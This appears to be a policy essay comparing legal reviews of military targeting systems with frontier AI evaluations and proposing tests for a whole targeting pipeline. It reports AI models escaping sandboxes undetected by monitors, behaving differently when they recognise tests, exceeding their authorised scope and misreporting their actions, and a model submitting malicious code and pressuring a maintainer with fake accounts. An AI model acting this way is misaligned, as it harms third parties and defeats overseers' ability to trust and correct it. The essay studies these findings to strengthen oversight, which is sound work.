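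The main forum for this debate is an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to another article in the Lieber Institute's series, the group's 2023 report, which states adopted by consensus, concluded that legal reviews of autonomous weapons must seek to assess whether forces can use the weapons lawfully. In the group, the ICRC supported reviews but stressed that autonomous weapons are difficult to review, and it focused on promoting new prohibitions and limits.

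Reaching Critical Will's *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists two sessions of the group for 2026, the second from 31 August to 4 September. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called on states to use the convention's Review Conference in November to mandate negotiations on a legal instrument. The June draft by the group's chair leaves out systems that need an operator's approval, so an instrument based on it would not cover the depot pipeline.

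Supporters of reviews accept much of the objection. Goussac and Liivoja write for the Lieber Institute that national reviews do not perform the same role or have the same effect as international measures. Few states are known to conduct reviews, and outsiders usually cannot check the results. A government determined to have a targeting system can appoint reviewers who will approve it.

But reviews would still be necessary under new rules. Suppose a treaty required meaningful human control over every attack. The depot pipeline would appear to comply, because an officer approves each strike. Somebody would have to examine the screen, the workload and the record of rejected proposals to find out whether that officer has any real control. For now, only the state that owns the pipeline can do this, because there is no international body to check.

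International rules could still improve national reviews. If they required states to review connected systems together, a lawyer would have grounds to demand the specifications of both the harm estimator and the scheduler, even if the air force had bought them separately.

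## Do evaluations of frontier AI models have the same gaps?

Evaluations of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have the same main gap as legal weapons reviews. Evaluators mostly test one developer's model, alone or as an agent with tools, and no rules for frontier models cover a military system that a customer assembles from several models. The developer usually sets the standard and decides what happens after a bad result. But developers and outside evaluators publish much more than defence ministries do, including findings that embarrass them.

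### The two practices compared

Weapons reviewers ask whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, while evaluators of frontier AI models mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, or dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users.

| | Legal weapons review | Frontier AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Study, development, purchase or adoption of something new | Usually the planned release of a new model |
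| Evaluator | The state's own lawyers or committee | The developer, sometimes with a government institute or nonprofit |
| What they examine | Usually one weapon in its normal or expected use | Usually one model, alone or as an agent with tools |
| Standard | International law that binds the state | Mostly the developer's own thresholds |
| Publication | Rare, except in the Netherlands | Common, but the developer can often withhold evidence |
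| After a bad result | Rejection, redesign or conditions of use | More safeguards, delay or no release, mostly as the developer decides |
| Repetition | After a significant change, if someone notices it | With most new versions |

Under Article 36, weapons reviews should start at the study stage, whereas most evaluations of frontier models take place shortly before release. By then, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a company may already be using the model internally to help build its successor, while the public knows only the previous generation.

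Frontier evaluators repeat their tests more often, because developers release new versions every few months. In the second half of 2026, outside evaluators reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A new version number is a clearer trigger for retesting than the "material" change that weapons lawyers look for. But a customer can give an agent new tools or connect it to another program without a new model version, and that would not prompt the developer to retest.

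### Who sets the rules

Developers write most of the rules for evaluating frontier AI models. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it will add if a model reaches a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists frameworks from companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, whereas a defence ministry cannot rewrite international humanitarian law.

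In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The code of practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it send a report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and with some exceptions they must also involve outside evaluators. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can fine a developer and order it to withdraw a model. No international body has comparable power over a state's weapons reviews.

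Britain relies on AI developers to cooperate with testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. METR did assess the model before its release, so it had some outside scrutiny, but from an evaluator that Anthropic had agreed to work with.

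In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A formally voluntary arrangement can therefore coexist with consequences as severe as a weapons reviewer's refusal. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders know little about what counts as a bad result.

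Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These promises implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore have to start before they know which standards to audit against.

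### What system cards cover

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Three recent cards from Anthropic show what such reports test.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes METR's (2026) assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. The assessment thus covers the model's test scores and the work of a single agent.

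The card for Mythos 5.2 reports an automated audit of the model's behaviour that includes readings of its internal states. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox to see whether the model would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

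The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up of research at 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A figure like this measures how fast staff, models and computers make progress together, but it doesn't show where misunderstandings occur between them.

None of these tests connects the model to another company's model, so a customer cannot learn from the 3.1 per cent figure how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it receives a target list from a rival's classifier. Other developers' cards may differ.

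Evaluators do sometimes test an assembled system, mainly the one a developer uses to monitor its own agents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR published the result in March 2026. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

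AISI also tested a combination, having models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions but could not read their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

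These percentages come from one particular model, monitor and sandbox. A monitor that also read the model's reasoning might have caught more escapes. Escapes that needed the most complicated steps almost always set off an alarm. A pipeline review needs this kind of evidence because testing the model or the monitor separately would not have produced it.

### Systems that customers assemble

Suppose the harm estimator and the scheduler in the depot pipeline run on models from different developers. Neither developer knows how the air force has connected the models, so both could publish long, honest system cards that don't mention the evening strike, and only the air force could test the connection.

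The European code partly covers such connections. Developers who sign it must test a model with tools and surrounding software like those in its expected use, a standard similar to "normal or expected use" in weapons reviews. The code also lists poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that may create risk. But a developer can only test the uses it plans or knows about, and an armed force is unlikely to tell a supplier how its targeting works.

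A company that assembles a civilian system for a purpose the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, has its own duties for the finished product. But the act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion concerns systems rather than models, so it exempts an army's pipeline, but a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public must still evaluate the model, even if the army also buys it.

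According to the AI Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. That law includes IHL and Article 36, but states have not agreed on whether Article 36 requires a review of targeting software. A pipeline built in Europe could therefore fall outside the AI Act because it is military, and outside weapons review because its owner does not regard it as a weapon.

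Military testers could fill the gap, but they would face some of the same problems as the developers. Richard and colleagues write that evaluating frontier models is still an open problem for the companies that make them, partly because those companies cannot interpret their models' internal workings. They have to observe how a model responds to chosen inputs, which always leaves some behaviour unobserved. Software around the model can limit the consequences of that behaviour but cannot remove the uncertainty about it.

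### Anthropic and the redacted evidence

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and had access to internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models. Probably few weapons reviews have had an outside check this deep.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The published part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1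 to 2.9 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

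The company's reason for removing the text is plausible, since a rival could use a description of what speeds up research. It is also convenient for the company, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed text needed protection. Defence ministries give a similar reason for keeping their weapons' weaknesses secret.

Readers of METR's assessment still know more about what is missing than readers of most statements about weapons reviews. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether important findings depended on the redacted text. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, Parliament learned from the British statement on the Charm-3 tank round only that forces could use the round lawfully.

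METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was only just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Both versions put the estimate below two, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a larger gap. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

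The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It is unclear whether METR's work prompted this statement.

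The evaluators still depended on the company. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work before METR had reached a conclusion. METR takes no payment for such work, but it needs access, and it noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A defence ministry that let an outside group examine a targeting pipeline could put that group in the same position. If the ministry then redacted the results for the links between stages, it would remove the evidence most likely to reveal a composition failure.

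### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model had not quite met its safety standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other whether it correctly reported what it had done during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls this combination potentially dangerous because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is hard to catch.

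The same weaknesses would be serious in a pipeline, where each stage relies on the previous stage's report. Suppose the air force requires the scheduler to request a new estimate of civilian harm whenever a strike moves to a different hour. If the scheduler falsely reports doing so, the officer will see the new strike time beside an estimate made for the old one. A test of a single agent can therefore reveal a danger to the whole chain, if it checks for honest reporting as well as correct schedules.

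The decision also shows that an unfavorable evaluation can stop a product that its maker had good commercial reasons to sell. Public equivalents are hard to find in weapons review, where a doubtful request may be dropped before anyone records a refusal.

OpenAI's comparison with the previous model is also useful, because it can show that a new model deceives more than the old one even if people disagree about how much deception is acceptable. But the previous model may have been bad too, and small declines can add up, as with the quarterly updates to the identification program.

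Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit but should not have been the one to decide. A private company set the standard, ran the tests and chose the consequence, and another company with the same results might have released the model. Weapons review has a similar weakness, because the government that wants the weapon also appoints the reviewers, though a ministry's lawyers at least apply rules that the ministry did not write alone. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its next release by weeks but did not end the model line.

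### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike a missile, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, and the UK institute's findings of December 2026 suggest that recent models often consider whether they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

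Anthropic's own audit used a stricter criterion and produced a lower figure. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model's internal states indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. For Opus 5.5 the share was 36 per cent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card includes little or no information about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The model might have become more careful, in which case the audit makes it look safer than it is, or it might have taken more risks because it thought nothing was real.

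If testers run 1,000 trials of a scheduling agent and it never breaks a rule, a common statistical rule of thumb lets them be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of violations is below 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. But if the agent suspects a test in 960 of those trials and behaves better whenever it does, only the other 40 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit for that behaviour rises to 3 divided by 40, or 7.5 per cent. If suspicion makes no difference to the agent's behaviour, all 1,000 trials count and the first limit is correct. The testers cannot know which limit applies without measuring how suspicion changes the agent's behaviour.

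The officer in the depot example also knows when a test is under way, so a trial of the whole pipeline could overstate the reliability of two stages.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that the opposite confusion can also occur. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found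 no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

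A realistic exercise is therefore not enough to evaluate a targeting pipeline. An agent that has been through many exercises might treat a live strike as another exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal. That seems right, because the model's reasoning about what was real turned out to be unreliable.

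Written reasoning may also become less useful to reviewers because models can solve harder problems without it. 凤凰网 reports that, in the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If an agent can settle a schedule without writing down its steps, a lawyer who reads its log may find no trace of the outdated estimate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

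### What frontier evaluators publish

Frontier evaluators disclose much more about how they reach their results than weapons reviewers do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes methods, results, robustness checks and an appendix on estimating task difficulty. METR measures a model partly by how long skilled people need for the tasks it can complete. Armies have no comparable published measurement for the staff who nominate targets.

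Evaluators also report often. From March to early November 2026, METR published at least ten assessments of particular models, risk reports or monitoring systems, but these vary a lot in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as fairly lightweight because it drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

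Some of the published findings are unfavourable to the company that gave access. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Its criticisms included the sample size of a staff survey and the framing of its questions. A weapons reviewer may well make the same criticisms of a manufacturer's trial data, but in most countries they would not be published.

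AISI also disclosed its own mistake, publishing a report on the July incident on 4 August. In October, AISI and Anthropic released separate analyses on the same day. Other laboratories could then check whether their test environments also gave agents access to the internet.

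## What would a review of a whole pipeline have to include?

A review of a whole pipeline could keep the legal side of weapons review, but it would treat the connected programs and the people who use them as one system. Engineers would run the whole chain on realistic cases, measure errors wherever one stage hands its output to the next, deliberately insert faults, and test the officers at their normal workload. The approval would expire on a set date. Engineers would need hundreds or thousands of trials to show that failures are rare, and changes to the pipeline could make the results out of date. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure, mostly on office and question-answering tasks, but nobody appears to have published a trial of all of it.

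### What to keep from weapons review

Weapons review has five features that would suit a pipeline with small changes. The British procedure, as the UK Ministry of Defence described it in 2016, has all of them:

1. The state decides before use. For a pipeline, that means before staff first plan real strikes with the connected programs, even if the air force bought each program years earlier.
2. The reviewers write an opinion and list their evidence, which would show whether anybody had read the scheduler's specification.
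3. They can attach conditions, for instance that strikes must follow within an hour of the estimate of civilian harm.
4. They record decisions not to review. Each record could name the connections that the lawyers assumed, so that a new connection reopens the question.
5. A second lawyer checks the advice and signs it.

A government that doubts whether Article 36 covers its pipeline could base the review on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets out a duty to respect the law and ensure respect for it. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) argues that this duty suits AI better because its wording is not limited to weapons, means and methods or to the period before use. The duty could therefore cover a scheduling program that nobody regards as a weapon, as well as changes made after the program enters service.

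### What counts as the pipeline?

The reviewers would first have to decide where the pipeline begins and ends. A practical rule is to include anything that could change which targets the officer approves, or when and how forces attack them. In the depot example, that covers the four programs, the officer, the screen, the number of proposals per shift and the database of available aircraft.

The project team would then draw a diagram and record, for every connection, what the first stage sends, what it leaves out, and how long the information stays valid. The entry for the connection between the harm estimator and the scheduler would read "expected casualties, without the hour", and a lawyer could spot the problem before any trial.

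Setting this boundary is harder for agents that pick up tools and memories as they work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to deceive its developers. The reviewers found it unclear where the evaluated system ended and how tools and accumulated context might change it in use.

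### The argument from test to use

The lawyers would need an assurance case, because a pile of test reports does not explain why the results should hold in an actual operation. For the depot pipeline, one part of the case might look like this:

- Claim: the harm estimate on the officer's screen applies to the planned hour of the strike.
- Evidence: in 300 trials with delays of up to twelve hours, the estimate always matched the hour.
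- Argument: the delays in the trials resemble those in the headquarters' own records, and the officers used the same screen and software as they will on duty.

The argument is the part most worth challenging. If the headquarters' records show that one strike in ten waits longer than twelve hours, the trials do not support the claim for those strikes.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that an assurance case also state which changes require a restriction or a new validation. It warns against combining evidence without considering whether the pieces depend on each other. Reports on the two image programs, for example, would not be independent if both manufacturers used the same photographs.

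*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may select, summarise or even produce the evidence. The file should therefore record which evidence came from such tools and who checked it.

### Trials of the whole chain

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) shows why engineers need to run the whole chain. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 solved the final statistical comparison when they received it as a separate task, but no agent passed that stage in any trial of the full pipeline. The researchers then repaired the most obviously weak stage by replacing the agents' poor body-tracking data with correct data partway through, but the final stage still failed every time. The study ran only three trials for each agent and task, so it shows a large drop but cannot measure it precisely.

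The trials also need a realistic mix of military and civilian objects. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, 52 per cent of approved targets were wrong. If engineers tested the same pipeline on 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian objects, only about 1 per cent of approved targets would be wrong.

Reviewers could take some of their situations from the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It catalogues realistic settings in which forces might use autonomous weapons for targeting. Reviewers would have to add the features of a pipeline, such as delays between stages and changes of shift.

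### Errors at each hand-over

At each hand-over, engineers should test the next stage on the previous stage's actual output. In the example with overlapping errors, this would have revealed a 40 per cent error rate for identification, instead of the 5 per cent found when it was tested separately.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how little separate stage tests may establish. In its example, an agent might complete a dangerous task in four steps. Evaluators prepare the starting point of each step and run the agent ten times from there, and it fails all 40 times. These results give 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task in service stays within 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

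Both figures also assume that the agent does no better from situations it reaches itself than from those the evaluators prepared. The stage tests do not check this, but engineers can partly check it by saving real intermediate outputs and starting trials from them.

Measurements at the hand-overs can also help predict how the whole system will behave. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents on the same questions with and without an inserted error, and compared what each agent received and produced. They used this to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on, then combined the estimates along the chain. As a simplified example, if one agent passes on half of an error and the next passes on 60 per cent of what it receives, 30 per cent of the original error reaches the end.

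Across six arrangements of agents and three Qwen models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering. An air force could use the method to choose which hand-over to test first, but it predicts how much an inserted error changes the answer, not how often the pipeline will fail.

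### Inserting faults on purpose

Engineers can introduce rare faults deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. They can delete the hour from an estimate, delay an aircraft or show both image programs the same disguised lorry, then check which stage detects the problem.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, did this with messages between AI agents in more than 29,000 runs. They checked that each fault had reached the receiving agent and, for comparison, sent the messages in fault-free runs through the same equipment. About 80 per cent of the runs with a successfully inserted fault failed. Where the records were complete, about 21 per cent of failures gave no immediate sign, but this share was 76 per cent when the fault removed part of a message. The depot failure is of this kind, because the harm estimate arrives in a valid format with the hour missing.

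The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the model. In a matched comparison, switching to a flat arrangement rescued between 19 and 27 per cent of the failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. The flat arrangement helped mainly when it gave agents another route to the missing evidence. In the depot pipeline, the harm estimator could give the officer such a route by sending its full output directly to the screen as well as to the scheduler. This would not help if the estimator itself had lost the hour.

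A trial with a well-chosen fault can provide far more evidence than an ordinary trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypothetical tests. In the first, an unsafe system fails nine times in ten and an acceptable one fails one time in ten, so a single pass cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to one ninth of what they were. In the second, an unsafe system fails 0.1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 0.05 per cent, so testers would need about 4,400 passes to cut the odds by the same factor.

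A test result can mislead if testers do not record what the agent saw. *SSCBench* (2026) studies whether agents that receive a false statement later encounter evidence against it, which depends on the tools they choose to use. If an agent accepts the false statement, engineers need to know whether it failed to look for the contradicting evidence or saw it and failed to use it, because they would repair these faults differently.

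Fault insertion can also test the safeguards. In experiments by Paul and Nandy, a combination of automatic cut-offs, quality checks between components and isolation of faulty components reduced average repair time by 71 per cent. Faster repair helps in an office system, but it cannot undo a strike, so a targeting pipeline would need to stop before it acts on faulty output.

### Testing the officers

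*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation. A pipeline review should evaluate human review the same way, because neither an officer's confidence nor a better screen is good evidence that the officer catches mistakes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen listing an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

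Engineers could measure what officers catch on duty by planting known errors among the real proposals, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If each officer saw 115 proposals in a shift, including one planted error, the air force would need 100 shifts to collect 100 results. If the officers caught 90 of the errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 83 and 94 per cent.

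Planting errors in a system that leads to real attacks is dangerous. A separate safeguard would have to stop the strike whenever an officer approved a false target, and engineers would have to test that safeguard first. Replaying recorded days in a training room would be safer, although the officers would know that no strike would follow.

The test must also give officers only as much time as they have on duty. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts for wrong financial figures that had been planted in them. It caught a third of these errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. People may behave differently, but an officer with four minutes per proposal can check more than an officer with 100 seconds.

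Reviewers should also ask how much human work the pipeline needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. An air force that compared only the accuracy scores could underestimate how many officers it needed for review.

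### How many clean trials are enough?

If a pipeline fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with n trials without a failure. When p is small, this is about 3/n, the rule of thumb used in the previous section.

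| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

The last row, which *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also calculates, shows that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean approvals are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

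*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of trials needed to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is below 5 per cent. Testers need 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. If they repair a fault, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

For the depot pipeline, the relevant failure is the officer approving a wrong target, so only approved targets count as trials. The officer approves about 90 correct targets in every 10,000 objects. To collect 300 approved targets, engineers would need about 33,000 objects whose true identity they know, and to collect 3,000 they would need about 330,000.

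A low failure rate per strike can still add up to many failures. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 90 strikes have a 60 per cent chance of including at least one wrong target. The reviewers should therefore state how many strikes they expect as well as the failure rate per strike.

### Testing 1,024 configurations

Suppose each of the five stages exists in four versions, such as different software releases for the programs and different screen layouts for the officer. There are then 4⁵, or 1,024, possible configurations. Testing each 300 times would take 307,200 trials.

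A *covering array*, the shortcut that reduced 243 combinations to 11 trials in an earlier example, also works here. For this pipeline, 16 configurations cover every pair of versions. Fewer would not be enough, because any two stages have 4 × 4 combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays.

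Covering every pair may not be enough, because the depot failure might occur only when the estimator omits the hour, the scheduler allows long delays and the screen does not show when the estimate was made. Any three stages have 64 combinations of versions, and the 16 configurations include only a quarter of them, so there is a three-in-four chance that they would miss a failure that depends on one particular combination. A set of 64 configurations would cover every combination of three versions.

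Engineers who run each configuration only once will also reliably catch only the failures that happen every time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in ten, they would have to run each configuration 29 times, which makes 464 runs for all 16 configurations.

### Dependent trials and changing systems

The 3/n rule is too optimistic if trials resemble each other. Suppose engineers run 300 trials, ten in each of 30 street scenes. If all ten trials in a scene always have the same result, the engineers have only 30 independent results, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The same problem arises if three officers make all 300 decisions.

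A pipeline that learns is also harder to test because it changes between trials. Engineers could erase its memory after each trial, but then they would be testing a system that nobody will use. It would be better to start trials from copies of the memory saved at different times in service, although this would show only how the pipeline behaved on those dates.

Declared updates also require new evidence. At the earlier rate of 16 significant updates a year, with 300 new trials for each, the air force needs 4,800 trials a year.

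The covering array is easier to update after a new release. Adding a fifth version of one program creates 256 new configurations, but testing four of them is enough to pair the new version with every version of the other stages. This works only if engineers can list the versions. An agent that chooses its own tools while running may create a configuration that the list doesn't cover.

### Expiry dates and rules from other industries

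Each approval should name the date or event that ends it and the official who must act. The approval for the depot pipeline might end after six months, or earlier if staff change a connection or officers catch fewer than 80 per cent of planted errors. The headquarters commander could be responsible for reporting changes, and the head of testing for repeating the measurements.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) would require a group of AI agents to be certified again after any change to the model, its instructions, its resources or the rules of the deployment. It also warns that results from one deployment do not carry over to another, although testers can repeat the procedure in the new one.

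Richard and colleagues identify several practices in other industries that armed forces could adapt.

| Industry | Practice | Possible use for the depot pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation and nuclear power | Changes in a system's behaviour can reopen its approval | A sudden fall in rejected proposals triggers a new review |
| Medical devices | A plan approves a limited range of changes in advance | The supplier may retrain detection if agreed error rates do not rise |
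| Automated driving | Developers declare the conditions for which a vehicle is designed and test within them | The approval covers certain terrain, weather and delays |

The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance on such change plans for medical devices in August 2024. Such a plan could spare the air force many full reviews, but for a pipeline it would have to include limits on the combined result, because the detection stage could stay within its agreed error rate and still begin to make the same mistakes as the identification stage.

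Automated driving is the most useful comparison for designing trials, because testers can sample from a declared range of conditions and report how much of that range they covered. But an enemy that learns the pipeline is not approved for use in fog can move its trucks in fog. Commanders would then have to do without the pipeline or use it outside the tested conditions.

Enemy action also complicates automatic triggers. A sudden change in the pipeline's output could mean the software has drifted, the enemy is deceiving it, or the battlefield has changed. Suspending the pipeline after every sudden change would let an enemy switch it off by provoking one. A safer rule would restrict the pipeline to its best-tested uses while engineers look for the cause.

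### Who could run the review?

For a military pipeline, the state's existing reviewers could write the legal opinion, and a test organisation outside the service that wants the pipeline could run the trials. The lawyers would help choose the faults to test, since they know which failures would matter legally. Someone at headquarters would have to report new connections.

Developers may withhold test data to protect trade secrets or because they fear liability, so governments should secure access to the data in the purchase contract, along with the right to test one company's program with another's.

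Small states may not be able to afford all this alone. SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews* notes that testing autonomous features requires significant money and expertise, which gives states a strong reason to share information. Allies could share scenarios, test software and collections of known faults, but each state would still have to test the connections in its own pipeline and reach its own legal conclusion.

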